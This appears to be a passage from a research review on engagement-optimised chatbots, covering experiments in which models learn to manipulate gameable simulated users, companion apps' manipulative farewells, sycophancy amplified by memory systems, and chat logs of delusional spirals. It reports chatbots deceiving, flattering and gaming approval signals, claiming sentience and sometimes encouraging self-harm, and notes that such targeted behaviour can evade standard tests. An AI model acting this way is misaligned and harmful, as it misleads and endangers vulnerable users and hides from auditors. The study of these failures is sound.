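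The tests probably missed the behaviour because they lacked the cues that triggered it. A quiz question, for example, contains no hint that the user is gullible. It is less likely that the chatbots had learned habits too narrow to matter elsewhere, since some habits did carry over to other settings, and a chatbot trained on action-advice also lied about bookings. A better test would examine replies to the kinds of conversation used in training. Usually only the developer has those conversations, so an outside auditor could run every public test and find nothing.

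### The objection to simulated users

The study used small models, and no real people rated the replies. The researchers accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful choices that make users happier, but say they wanted to show that manipulation *can* emerge, not to estimate how often it does. Only a small minority of real users would need to give this kind of feedback for it to emerge. An experiment on real people would have been expensive and, with subjects such as drug use, possibly unethical.

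They also cite a study from the same year by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real people about whether answers were correct. Paid reviewers should be harder to manipulate than users, because a chatbot normally knows nothing about the person reviewing it.

This is a good answer to the objection that most people would not behave like the simulated users, but it is weaker evidence that the simulation represented even the minority accurately. In most settings, the chatbot and the model rating it were both versions of Llama, so the chatbot may have learned some behaviors that Llama rates highly but a person would not.

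Later work gives some reason to worry about relying on simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing body of research in which language models play users who are more predictable and cooperative than real ones. According to *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), these simulators may also agree with a chatbot's errors, so a chatbot trained with them can learn to win their approval without doing the task well. Small details can also affect results. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), telling simulated users to say "please" and "thank you" less often moved 11 of 18 tasks into a different difficulty group.

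Eshuijs and colleagues have since partly answered the objection about model size by training 11 models, with between 0.5 and 14 billion weights, in adapted versions of therapy-talk, action-advice and political-questions. They made half of the users gameable and replaced KTO with GRPO, which compares several replies to the same prompt. GRPO limits training to behaviour that the model already produces fairly often.

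Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy-talk, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. They exploited them more in the other two settings, with correlations of 0.81 for action-advice and 0.72 for political-questions. The researchers then changed action-advice step by step to find out why the settings differed. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist removed the clear link between size and harm. The pattern came close to that of therapy-talk only after they also described vulnerable users explicitly and made both groups write in the same style. Larger models seem better at both heeding explicit warnings and exploiting subtle signs that someone wants approval.

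Safety training offered some protection. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful in therapy conversations as the smallest chatbots, while chatbots of the same size that had received it showed little or no harmful exploitation. But the experiment used simulated feedback and models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Half of its simulated users were gameable, so it also did not test whether a chatbot would identify such users if they made up only 2% of the total.

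### Evidence from real users

The closest real-world counterpart is a Meta experiment described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give a reply a heart, or "Love" reaction. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. They trained three versions of the chatbot, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on hearts, and compared them in an A/B test. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

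| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts. Replies became more cheerful, and the version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye over and over. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the training had rewarded farewells. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a chatbot's approval may influence people most. They were still rare, rising from about 0.10% of replies to 0.13%.

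The experiment is good evidence that training a chatbot on real users' approval changes its behaviour, and that it learns to exploit the approval signal. However, repeated goodbyes are much less serious than encouraging addiction. Han and colleagues broke down their results by type of conversation but did not compare vulnerable users with others.

Meta had a related problem with its social chatbots, which it trained explicitly to increase engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions. The reward model strongly preferred version 12 on conversations from users, but in live tests the average engagement of active users fell by 2.9%. Both this failure and the goodbyes affected enough conversations to show up in Meta's overall figures, and Meta noticed them. Flattery aimed at a small group could raise those figures slightly, giving the company no reason to investigate.

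Anthropic has examined whether real users approve of harmful replies. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran an automated classifier on more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Conversations where this risk was moderate or severe received an above-average share of thumbs-ups. So did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but the share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or judgement in ways they seemed to regret. A thumbs-down can warn a company about harm that the user has noticed, but a user who has come to believe something false may well give a thumbs-up.

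These ratings come from people who chose to give them, and they don't show how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in 1,000 posed a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, and about one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. At least 31,000, or about 2%, showed moderate or severe vulnerability. This happens to match the percentage in the experiment, but a vulnerable person won't necessarily reward bad advice.

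Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing replies by its scores did not substantially change the rate of risky ones. Training on broader judgements may therefore avoid the strong incentive towards risky replies that raw thumbs-ups would create, but this model did not reliably discourage them.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), another study from Meta, is the most direct challenge to the idea that human approval teaches flattery. The researchers examined three large collections of human choices between chatbot replies. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. These differences were often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement.

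This weakens the claim that people in general reward flattery, but it matters less for the targeting result, which needs only a minority to do so. The preference for agreement was stronger when users seemed less open to disagreement. It also varied with who was judging. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, visitors to a public comparison website favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited in five countries to represent diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The researchers did not train a chatbot on these choices, so they could not measure how much flattery each dataset would produce.

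They also found that a chatbot can adapt its flattery to a user without further training. They gave 14 existing models a short profile of a fictional user just before that user's question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases in individual models ranging from 0.3 to 21.4 points. Giving the models another user's profile made little difference. So if a deployed chatbot flatters its most suggestible users, the cause could be the information it stores about them, whether or not it was trained on their thumbs-ups.

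## Companion apps built to keep people talking

A companion chatbot is one designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant. Apps such as Character.AI, Replika, Talkie and Chai earn money from some mix of subscriptions, in-app purchases and adverts, so their makers have a financial reason to keep people talking. Users of Character.AI and Chai spent almost five times as many minutes a day in those apps as ChatGPT users did in ChatGPT, according to market data in The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025). Chai published a paper on how to optimise for time spent, which OpenAI denies doing.

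### How Chai trained for engagement

In 2023 Chai's chatbot ran on GPT-J, a small open model with six billion weights. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, set out to make it "prioritize user engagement to enhance retention". Paying people to rank replies is slow and expensive, so they took their labels from what users did. They had 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a reply from the chatbot, with a record of what happened next. They tried three kinds of label:

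- **Continuation:** a reply was engaging if the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages, such as one or two.
- **Retry:** a reply was engaging if the user did not press the button for a different one.
- **Rating:** a reply was engaging if the user gave it enough stars out of four. The app asked for ratings on 5% of replies.

The researchers trained a reward model to estimate how likely a reply was to receive the label, given the recent conversation. At each turn, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

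This method, best-of-N sampling, can change a chatbot's behaviour substantially without changing its weights. Suppose one candidate reply in ten ends on a cliffhanger and the reward model always scores those replies highest. With four candidates, the chance that at least one ends on a cliffhanger is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%, so users see cliffhangers more than three times as often. With 16 candidates, the chance is 81%. Irvine and colleagues found that going from four candidates to 16 lengthened conversations by about 14%, but they stayed with four because of cost and delay. An extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%.

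They tested three versions of the reward model on new users for 30 days, against the same chatbot without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The largest gain in conversation length across all the tests was 70%. These gains are relative, so if 10% of users had been returning on day 30, a 30% gain would raise that to 13%.

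The version that prolonged conversations the most improved retention the least. People who ask for another reply are usually unhappy with the one they got, so avoiding replies that users want replaced is close to ordinary quality control, and much of the gain in retention may have come from better writing. The continuation label is more worrying because it marks any reply that ends a conversation as a failure. If a user types "goodnight" and the chatbot says it back, that reply counts as unengaging. A reply that draws out another message counts as a success, whether the user is enjoying the conversation or losing sleep because of it. The researchers measured conversation length, retries, ratings and retention, but not whether users were better off.

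### What Chai and its rivals have disclosed since

Chai has kept the same aim but published less detail. Its *Applied Research* page lists training on human feedback, choosing among candidate replies and routing users between models, and credits better AI for gains in "monetization and engagement". Its *AI Post Training* page advertises a 30% improvement in retention from blending several models. In a 2025 press release, Chai linked training on users' preferences to more engaging conversations and better retention on day 30. By July 2026, Apple was reviewing the app for the App Store, and Chai (2026) quoted its founder, William Beauchamp, as saying he believed the latest version was its safest yet.

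Meta has disclosed much more about the social chatbots it runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. According to *CharacterFlywheel*, the main reward signal came from paid annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used the predictions to help select replies for training. The researchers decided not to reward the chatbot directly for these reactions, partly because thumbs-ups, like the hearts in Meta's other experiment, tend to come at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

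Meta then tested each new version in a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the chatbots, and 19.4% in depth, which reflects how much active users did with them. Meta also tracked refusals, emojis and preachiness, but its list of measures does not include loneliness or dependence.

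Meta's researchers describe the methods of Character.AI and Replika as opaque. Most of what outsiders know about those apps comes from talking to their chatbots.

### What happens when users say goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of conversations among some of the longest. Because a farewell signals that the user is about to leave, the researchers examined how companion apps respond to it.

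Researchers audited six companion apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now." The apps' replies were real but the farewells were scripted, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells". Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply to a farewell was emotionally manipulative.

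| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. At the time, it sold no premium extras. Its result shows that a companion chatbot can let people end a conversation. But Flourish differs from the others in its purpose, characters and business model, so the audit can't isolate the reason for its result.

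Chai had publicly described its engagement training, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative replies of the five apps, which complicates the idea that such training explains them. A manipulative reply could come from a company's instructions or from a reward model that favours replies that keep users talking. It could also come from a chatbot playing a possessive boyfriend as written, since the researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells. Their audit is good evidence of how the apps behaved, but it doesn't establish that anyone designed them to behave that way.

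To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye, and the chatbot responded at random with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. Participants could leave immediately or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent |
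|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Physically restrains the user, in role-play | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Presses the user to answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Claims to need the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer. The widely quoted figure of "up to 14×" refers to the increase in messages, while time spent rose about sixfold, from 16 seconds to 98. An extra 82 seconds is trivial on one evening, but an app could use the same tactic every night.

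Participants also rated how they had felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why the hint worked. In a sample of people who stayed after it, everyone showed curiosity, often by asking what the chatbot wanted to say. Anger explained some of the extra messages under all five tactics but none of the extra time, probably because annoyed people sent a quick retort and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

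Many people stayed out of politeness. Across the five tactics, about three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to go, and 43% were polite about it. But the experiment may not match real life. Participants said goodbye when the software prompted them to, so they had no pressing reason to leave, and they had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. A user who has to be somewhere might ignore these tactics, while someone who has confided in the same character for a year might find them harder to resist.

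In the last study, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to abandon the app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 74 after the restraint and 70 after the claim of need. After the hint, which was the most effective tactic, it was 43, not significantly different from the neutral reply. A company that chose between versions by retention would therefore probably drop a chatbot that tries to restrain users and keep one that hints it has more to say.

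### Whether more use harms people

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial for MIT and OpenAI, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to use GPT-4o in ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations.

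Random assignment allows the trial to test the effects of format and topic, and both effects were very small. People who used either voice ended the trial slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, although the advantage faded with heavier use. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less dependent. These estimates adjust for time spent, which the format affected, so they are weaker evidence of cause and effect than a direct comparison of the groups.

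The trial's best-known finding is that people who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for how they were at the start. Heavy use may explain this correlation, but someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might also have become lonelier and turned to the chatbot more. All the participants used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than going without.

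OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* states that the findings on heavy use are not causal. It also describes an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, in which emotional engagement was rare and concentrated in a small group. An average across all users could easily hide an effect on that group. The results also do not transfer directly to companion apps, which 71.5% of the trial's participants had never used.

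A later British trial varied the chatbot's warmth directly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a direction in an open Meta model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship. They added or subtracted that direction to make five versions, from cold and formal to openly affectionate. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 adults a version to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

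At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points, but the gap in attachment had grown. Users of the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by an average of six points over the month, and became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The warmth had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

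The researchers classified 23% of participants as wanting their chatbot more while liking it less, which they regard as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would show this pattern. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, and the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level.

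The trial also measured how strongly users believed that AI systems really are conscious. After a month, users of the warmer versions scored about five points higher on this measure. A single conversation had no such effect. This belief isn't necessarily harmful, but the result is direct evidence that a chatbot's manner can change what people think is true.

Other studies have found that companions relieve loneliness, and much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compared them with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study it covers, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer worked better than texting with a companion, though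 the human pairs had briefly met beforehand. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of companion use with word games and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health, but companion users reported a stronger desire to connect with others.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also saw more people in person. The gap was still there two weeks after the break ended. Some participants described asking relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked ChatGPT.

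This trial is the best evidence that ordinary use can increase loneliness, but it is only weak evidence that engagement techniques are to blame. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and those who had used it for more minutes a day did not benefit more from stopping. The trial also lost 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group before the final survey, which could have skewed the comparison despite the researchers' adjustments.

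The evidence on long-term use of companion apps is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up about a year later, when only 37% responded. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. But unhappiness may also lead people to keep using a companion.

### Replacing engagement as the objective

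The British trial gives the strongest reason to distrust retention as a target, because people kept wanting a chatbot that they liked less than before and that had no measurable benefit for their health. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies offer at least one mode optimized for users' long-term well-being instead of their immediate approval. Users would opt in and choose a role for the chatbot: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would have to explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. Training would reward later outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals.

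Such outcomes are easier to measure when a company is choosing between two versions of a chatbot than when it is training one. The company could assign users to a version at random and survey them a month later. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size that Zhao and colleagues found, it would need roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 completed surveys for each version, using the conventional thresholds for statistical error. If only 37% of users replied, it would need to start with about 4,200 people per version. An app with millions of users could easily include that many, although those who replied might not be typical.

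Training needs a score for each reply, but participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial exchanged more than 300 messages each, on average, and gave only one final loneliness score. Working out which messages made someone more or less lonely is very hard. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem and argue that training therefore drifts back towards plentiful signals, such as approval. A company could train a reward model to predict the later survey answers, much as Chai's predicted the next message, but the chatbot might then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

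Collecting ratings later would be a cheaper partial remedy. Kirk and colleagues found that over 20 sessions, the warmer chatbots lost 62% of their advantage in engagingness, so fourth-week ratings would still reward warmth somewhat, but much less than first-day ratings.

Companies also have little commercial reason to adopt a measure that sometimes favours less use. An opt-in coaching mode avoids imposing one idea of a good life on everyone, but the people most attached to a flattering companion may be the least likely to turn it on.

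Well-being surveys could also miss false beliefs, the harm that matters most here. Anderson and colleagues include more accurate beliefs among the outcomes worth pursuing, but a questionnaire about mood or purpose does not measure accuracy. For example, a user who has wrongly become convinced that he has made a historic discovery may report that his life is more meaningful than ever.

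## Delusional spirals in chat logs

Chat logs record how a delusion grows message by message, which a questionnaire can miss. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examines delusional spirals, long exchanges in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together. It analyses the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did.

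Some participants answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who feel AI has harmed them. Their logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. One person accounted for nearly a third of all messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

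The spirals often began with ordinary requests. One user discussed physics with the chatbot, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with a character the chatbot played. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

### How the researchers coded the messages

The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and settled on 28 codes for what users and chatbots did. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted each code, with the three messages before it as context. A score of seven usually counted as a match, but codes about self-harm and violence needed a nine.

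To check the results, three people independently judged each of 560 messages. Gemini agreed with the majority 78% of the time. It counted 116 matches that the majority rejected and missed eight. Its reliability varied widely between codes.

| Behaviour | Average share of that speaker's messages | Gemini's matches that human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
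| Chatbot brings in themes such as awakening or emergence | 42% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 37% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21% | 13 of 14 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The shares are averages across participants, so the heaviest user doesn't dominate them. More than 70% of chatbot messages contained at least one marker of sycophancy, although the paper also gives the figure as more than 80%. One marker is summarising what the user has just said, which good listeners also do. Telling users that their ideas have historic importance is more worrying, but Gemini was poor at identifying it. Its matches put the share at 37.5%, but if human raters confirmed only four in 13 of them across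 the logs, the true share would be about 12%.

In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in at least five messages. Every user treated it as sentient at some point, and 15 expressed romantic interest in it at least five times.

The researchers checked by hand every message that Gemini had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent messages. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56% of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 10%. The paper gives two figures, 33% and 17%, for how often chatbots encouraged violence after violent messages. Both figures are uncertain because human raters confirmed only three of ten replies that Gemini had labelled as facilitating violence, and only two participants had sent five or more violent messages.

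### What occurred more in long conversations

For each code, the researchers estimated how much conversation was still to come after a message that contained it:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed)

A conversation's expected remaining length is *e*^β₁ times as great with the code as without it. After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long. Claims of sentience also predicted longer conversations.

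Declarations of love may be followed by more messages without causing them, whereas the emotional farewells on companion apps do keep people talking. An average message in a 1,000-message conversation has about 500 messages after it, while one in a ten-message conversation has about five. Anything more common in long conversations will therefore predict many remaining messages, whether it prolonged the conversation or only appeared because the user was already absorbed. The statistical model also didn't adjust for differences between users, so a few people with very long romantic conversations could account for much of the result.

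After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. The chatbots were at least reciprocating, and by claiming sentience they often gave users a reason to think the affection was real.

### The limits of a sample chosen for harm

The logs cannot show how common delusional spirals are, because the researchers looked for people who had been through one. They also excluded logs without evidence of delusions, which is why all 19 contain them.

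The lack of a comparison group is a larger problem. Suppose a chatbot claimed to be sentient in 90 of 100 logs from users who were harmed and in 900 of 1,000 logs from equally heavy users who were not. The rate would be 90% in both groups, so a psychiatrist could not use the claim to identify who was in danger. GPT-4o's prominence in the logs is hard to interpret for the same reason, since it was ChatGPT's default model for much of the period and would probably be common in other users' logs too.

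A later experiment illustrates how much selection can distort the rates. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of the participants, chosen because the chatbot had behaved badly in them, and had other models answer the same user messages. It also tested GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies whose model was known. GPT-4o's new replies showed delusional behaviour 50% of the time, compared with 86% for the originals. Differences between ChatGPT and the version of the model available to researchers may explain some of the gap, but selecting the worst examples should also produce a drop.

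### Who was leading whom

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same 19 people's logs to test whether chatbots influenced users or merely echoed them. In its statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with every turn. The study estimated the influence's initial strength and its half-life, the number of turns it takes to fall by half, separately for chatbots' influence on users and users' influence on chatbots.

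| Direction of influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average influence across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Strength and average influence are in log-odds, so an average of 1.09 means that the odds of a delusional reply were about tripled (*e*^1.09). A user's delusional message strongly affected the next reply, but the effect almost vanished within a few turns. The chatbot's own delusional messages still had about a quarter of their initial effect on its replies five turns later. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel because it keeps a delusion going after the user starts it.

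The model fitted the logs much worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user. This is evidence that the chatbot did not merely echo the user, but it shows only that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's later ones. If a user became more unwell over an evening, both sides' messages could become more delusional without the chatbot having made the user worse. The labelling method could also exaggerate the influence, because the model that labelled each user message also saw the messages before it. A delusional chatbot reply just before an ambiguous message may have made that message look delusional.

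The chatbot's influence on itself is easier to believe, because a language model generates each reply from text that includes its earlier replies. A new chat should therefore interrupt the spiral, unless something carries the belief over from the old one.

### How a belief returns to its holder

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe a loop in which a chatbot validates a belief, the user holds it more firmly, and the firmer belief shapes the next reply. Their title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion. With Ruth, who suspects her upstairs neighbour of recording her, the loop could run as follows:

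1. Ruth describes her suspicion, and the chatbot replies that it sounds plausible.
2. Both messages stay in the context, the text the model receives each time it writes a reply. A reply that continues to take the suspicion seriously now fits the conversation better than one that abruptly questions it.
3. Ruth asks for more detail. The chatbot supplies a possible method of recording, which also enters the context.
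4. After the chat, a memory system condenses it into a short note, such as "Neighbour is recording her". The note leaves out the fact that the chatbot had suggested the method, along with any doubts it had raised.
5. In a later chat about her insomnia, the chatbot draws on the note and blames the recording.
6. Ruth takes this as confirmation. She states the belief with more confidence, and the system stores the stronger version.

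Dohnány and colleagues simulated part of this loop in 300 ten-turn conversations, with GPT-4o mini playing both the user and the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. However, they had told the chatbot to behave in one of six ways, some of which encouraged paranoia. A simulated user also has no beliefs to change. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), another study with simulated users, delusional language escalated much less when the chatbot adjusted its replies to signs of delusion.

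### Tests of memory and long context

Stored notes seem to be the riskiest part of the loop. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, a study from the AI company Writer, generated chats in which a user expressed a mistaken belief. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the full chat or the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's mistaken answer. These were the results for GPT-5.2:

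| What the model received | Moral questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full earlier chat | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |

On the moral questions, Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 notes, so a sentence or two could do more harm than the whole conversation. The notes tended to keep the user's belief but leave out the assistant's correction. When the researchers had the assistant challenge the user in the original chat instead of supporting them, sycophancy with Mem0 fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. It fell to 6.9% if the user also accepted the correction, but this offers little reassurance about delusions, which by definition resist correction.

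Memory spread true beliefs just as well. When the user had been right and the model wrong, notes led the model to the correct answer on 72% to 87% of moral questions. The systems store users' beliefs without distinguishing sound ones from unsound ones.

Results from real conversations are more mixed. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten situations in which an online forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person was in the wrong.

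A memory profile condensed from the student's chats raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The full chats raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively. For Llama 4 Scout, the full chats raised the rate by 25 points, while the profile made no significant difference. Neither significantly changed the rate for GPT-5.1. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile may have mattered more than the information in it. If so, a company could reduce the problem by rewording the instruction, without deleting users' data.

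GPT-5.2 did badly with stored notes on moral questions, so GPT-5.1's result does not mean that later OpenAI models are immune. Switching memory off reduced sycophancy in all five models tested in *PersistBench* (2026), but the average failure rate was still about 30%.

The length of a conversation seems to matter less than its content. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that a long conversation about maths, science and coding slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, by 1.5 percentage points. Long conversations that revealed personal details raised it by about two points, even when the conversations were someone else's. The effect of a matching user profile fell from seven points to about four when the long technical conversation came between the profile and the question.

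In delusional conversations, a longer history may make a chatbot's replies more harmful. *DelusionEval*, by Moore and colleagues, tested this by restoring earlier parts of the original logs. Each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and expressions of attachment by about six, and made replies about four points less likely to discourage harm, but had no detectable effect on sycophancy. A chatbot could therefore pass a test for sycophancy late in a conversation while becoming more likely to agree that it is conscious or that the user has special powers.

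These results are consistent with OpenAI's remark that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but not broadly. Memory's effect depends largely on the model and on how the memory system summarises the user.

GPT-5.4 behaved delusionally in 16% of its replies to the same harmful logs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also newer than GPT-4o, did so in 64%. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested the ChatGPT website directly and found about three times as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o as from GPT-5. They also found nearly twice as much from GPT-4o through the API, which most researchers use, as on the website, so laboratory rates are a poor guide to what users encountered. They used temporary chats, so they didn't measure the effect of ChatGPT's memory.

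### What sycophantic replies do to users

The studies of memory measure the chatbot's behaviour, but users might ignore a flattering reply. Cheng and colleagues tested whether they do in two randomised experiments with 1,604 people, comparing sycophantic replies about personal conflicts with less agreeable ones. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

Sycophantic replies made people more certain they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. People also rated these replies higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A service that chose between versions by ratings or return visits would therefore have favoured the sycophantic one.

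Cheng and colleagues assigned the replies at random, so their study is strong evidence that a chatbot's agreement can change what people believe about themselves and others. But it concerns everyday quarrels and what people intended to do immediately afterwards. Becoming surer that a flatmate was rude is very different from developing psychosis. In the month-long British trial, warmer chatbots increased people's belief that AI is conscious, which is closer to the themes in the logs.

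### Tests on extremist beliefs

Extremist beliefs can also grow in private conversation, where nobody else is there to object. In July 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism, published *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026). The researchers sent ten chatbots prompts expressing antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, and graded about 1,800 replies. The prompts moved from early curiosity to settled belief to possible action.

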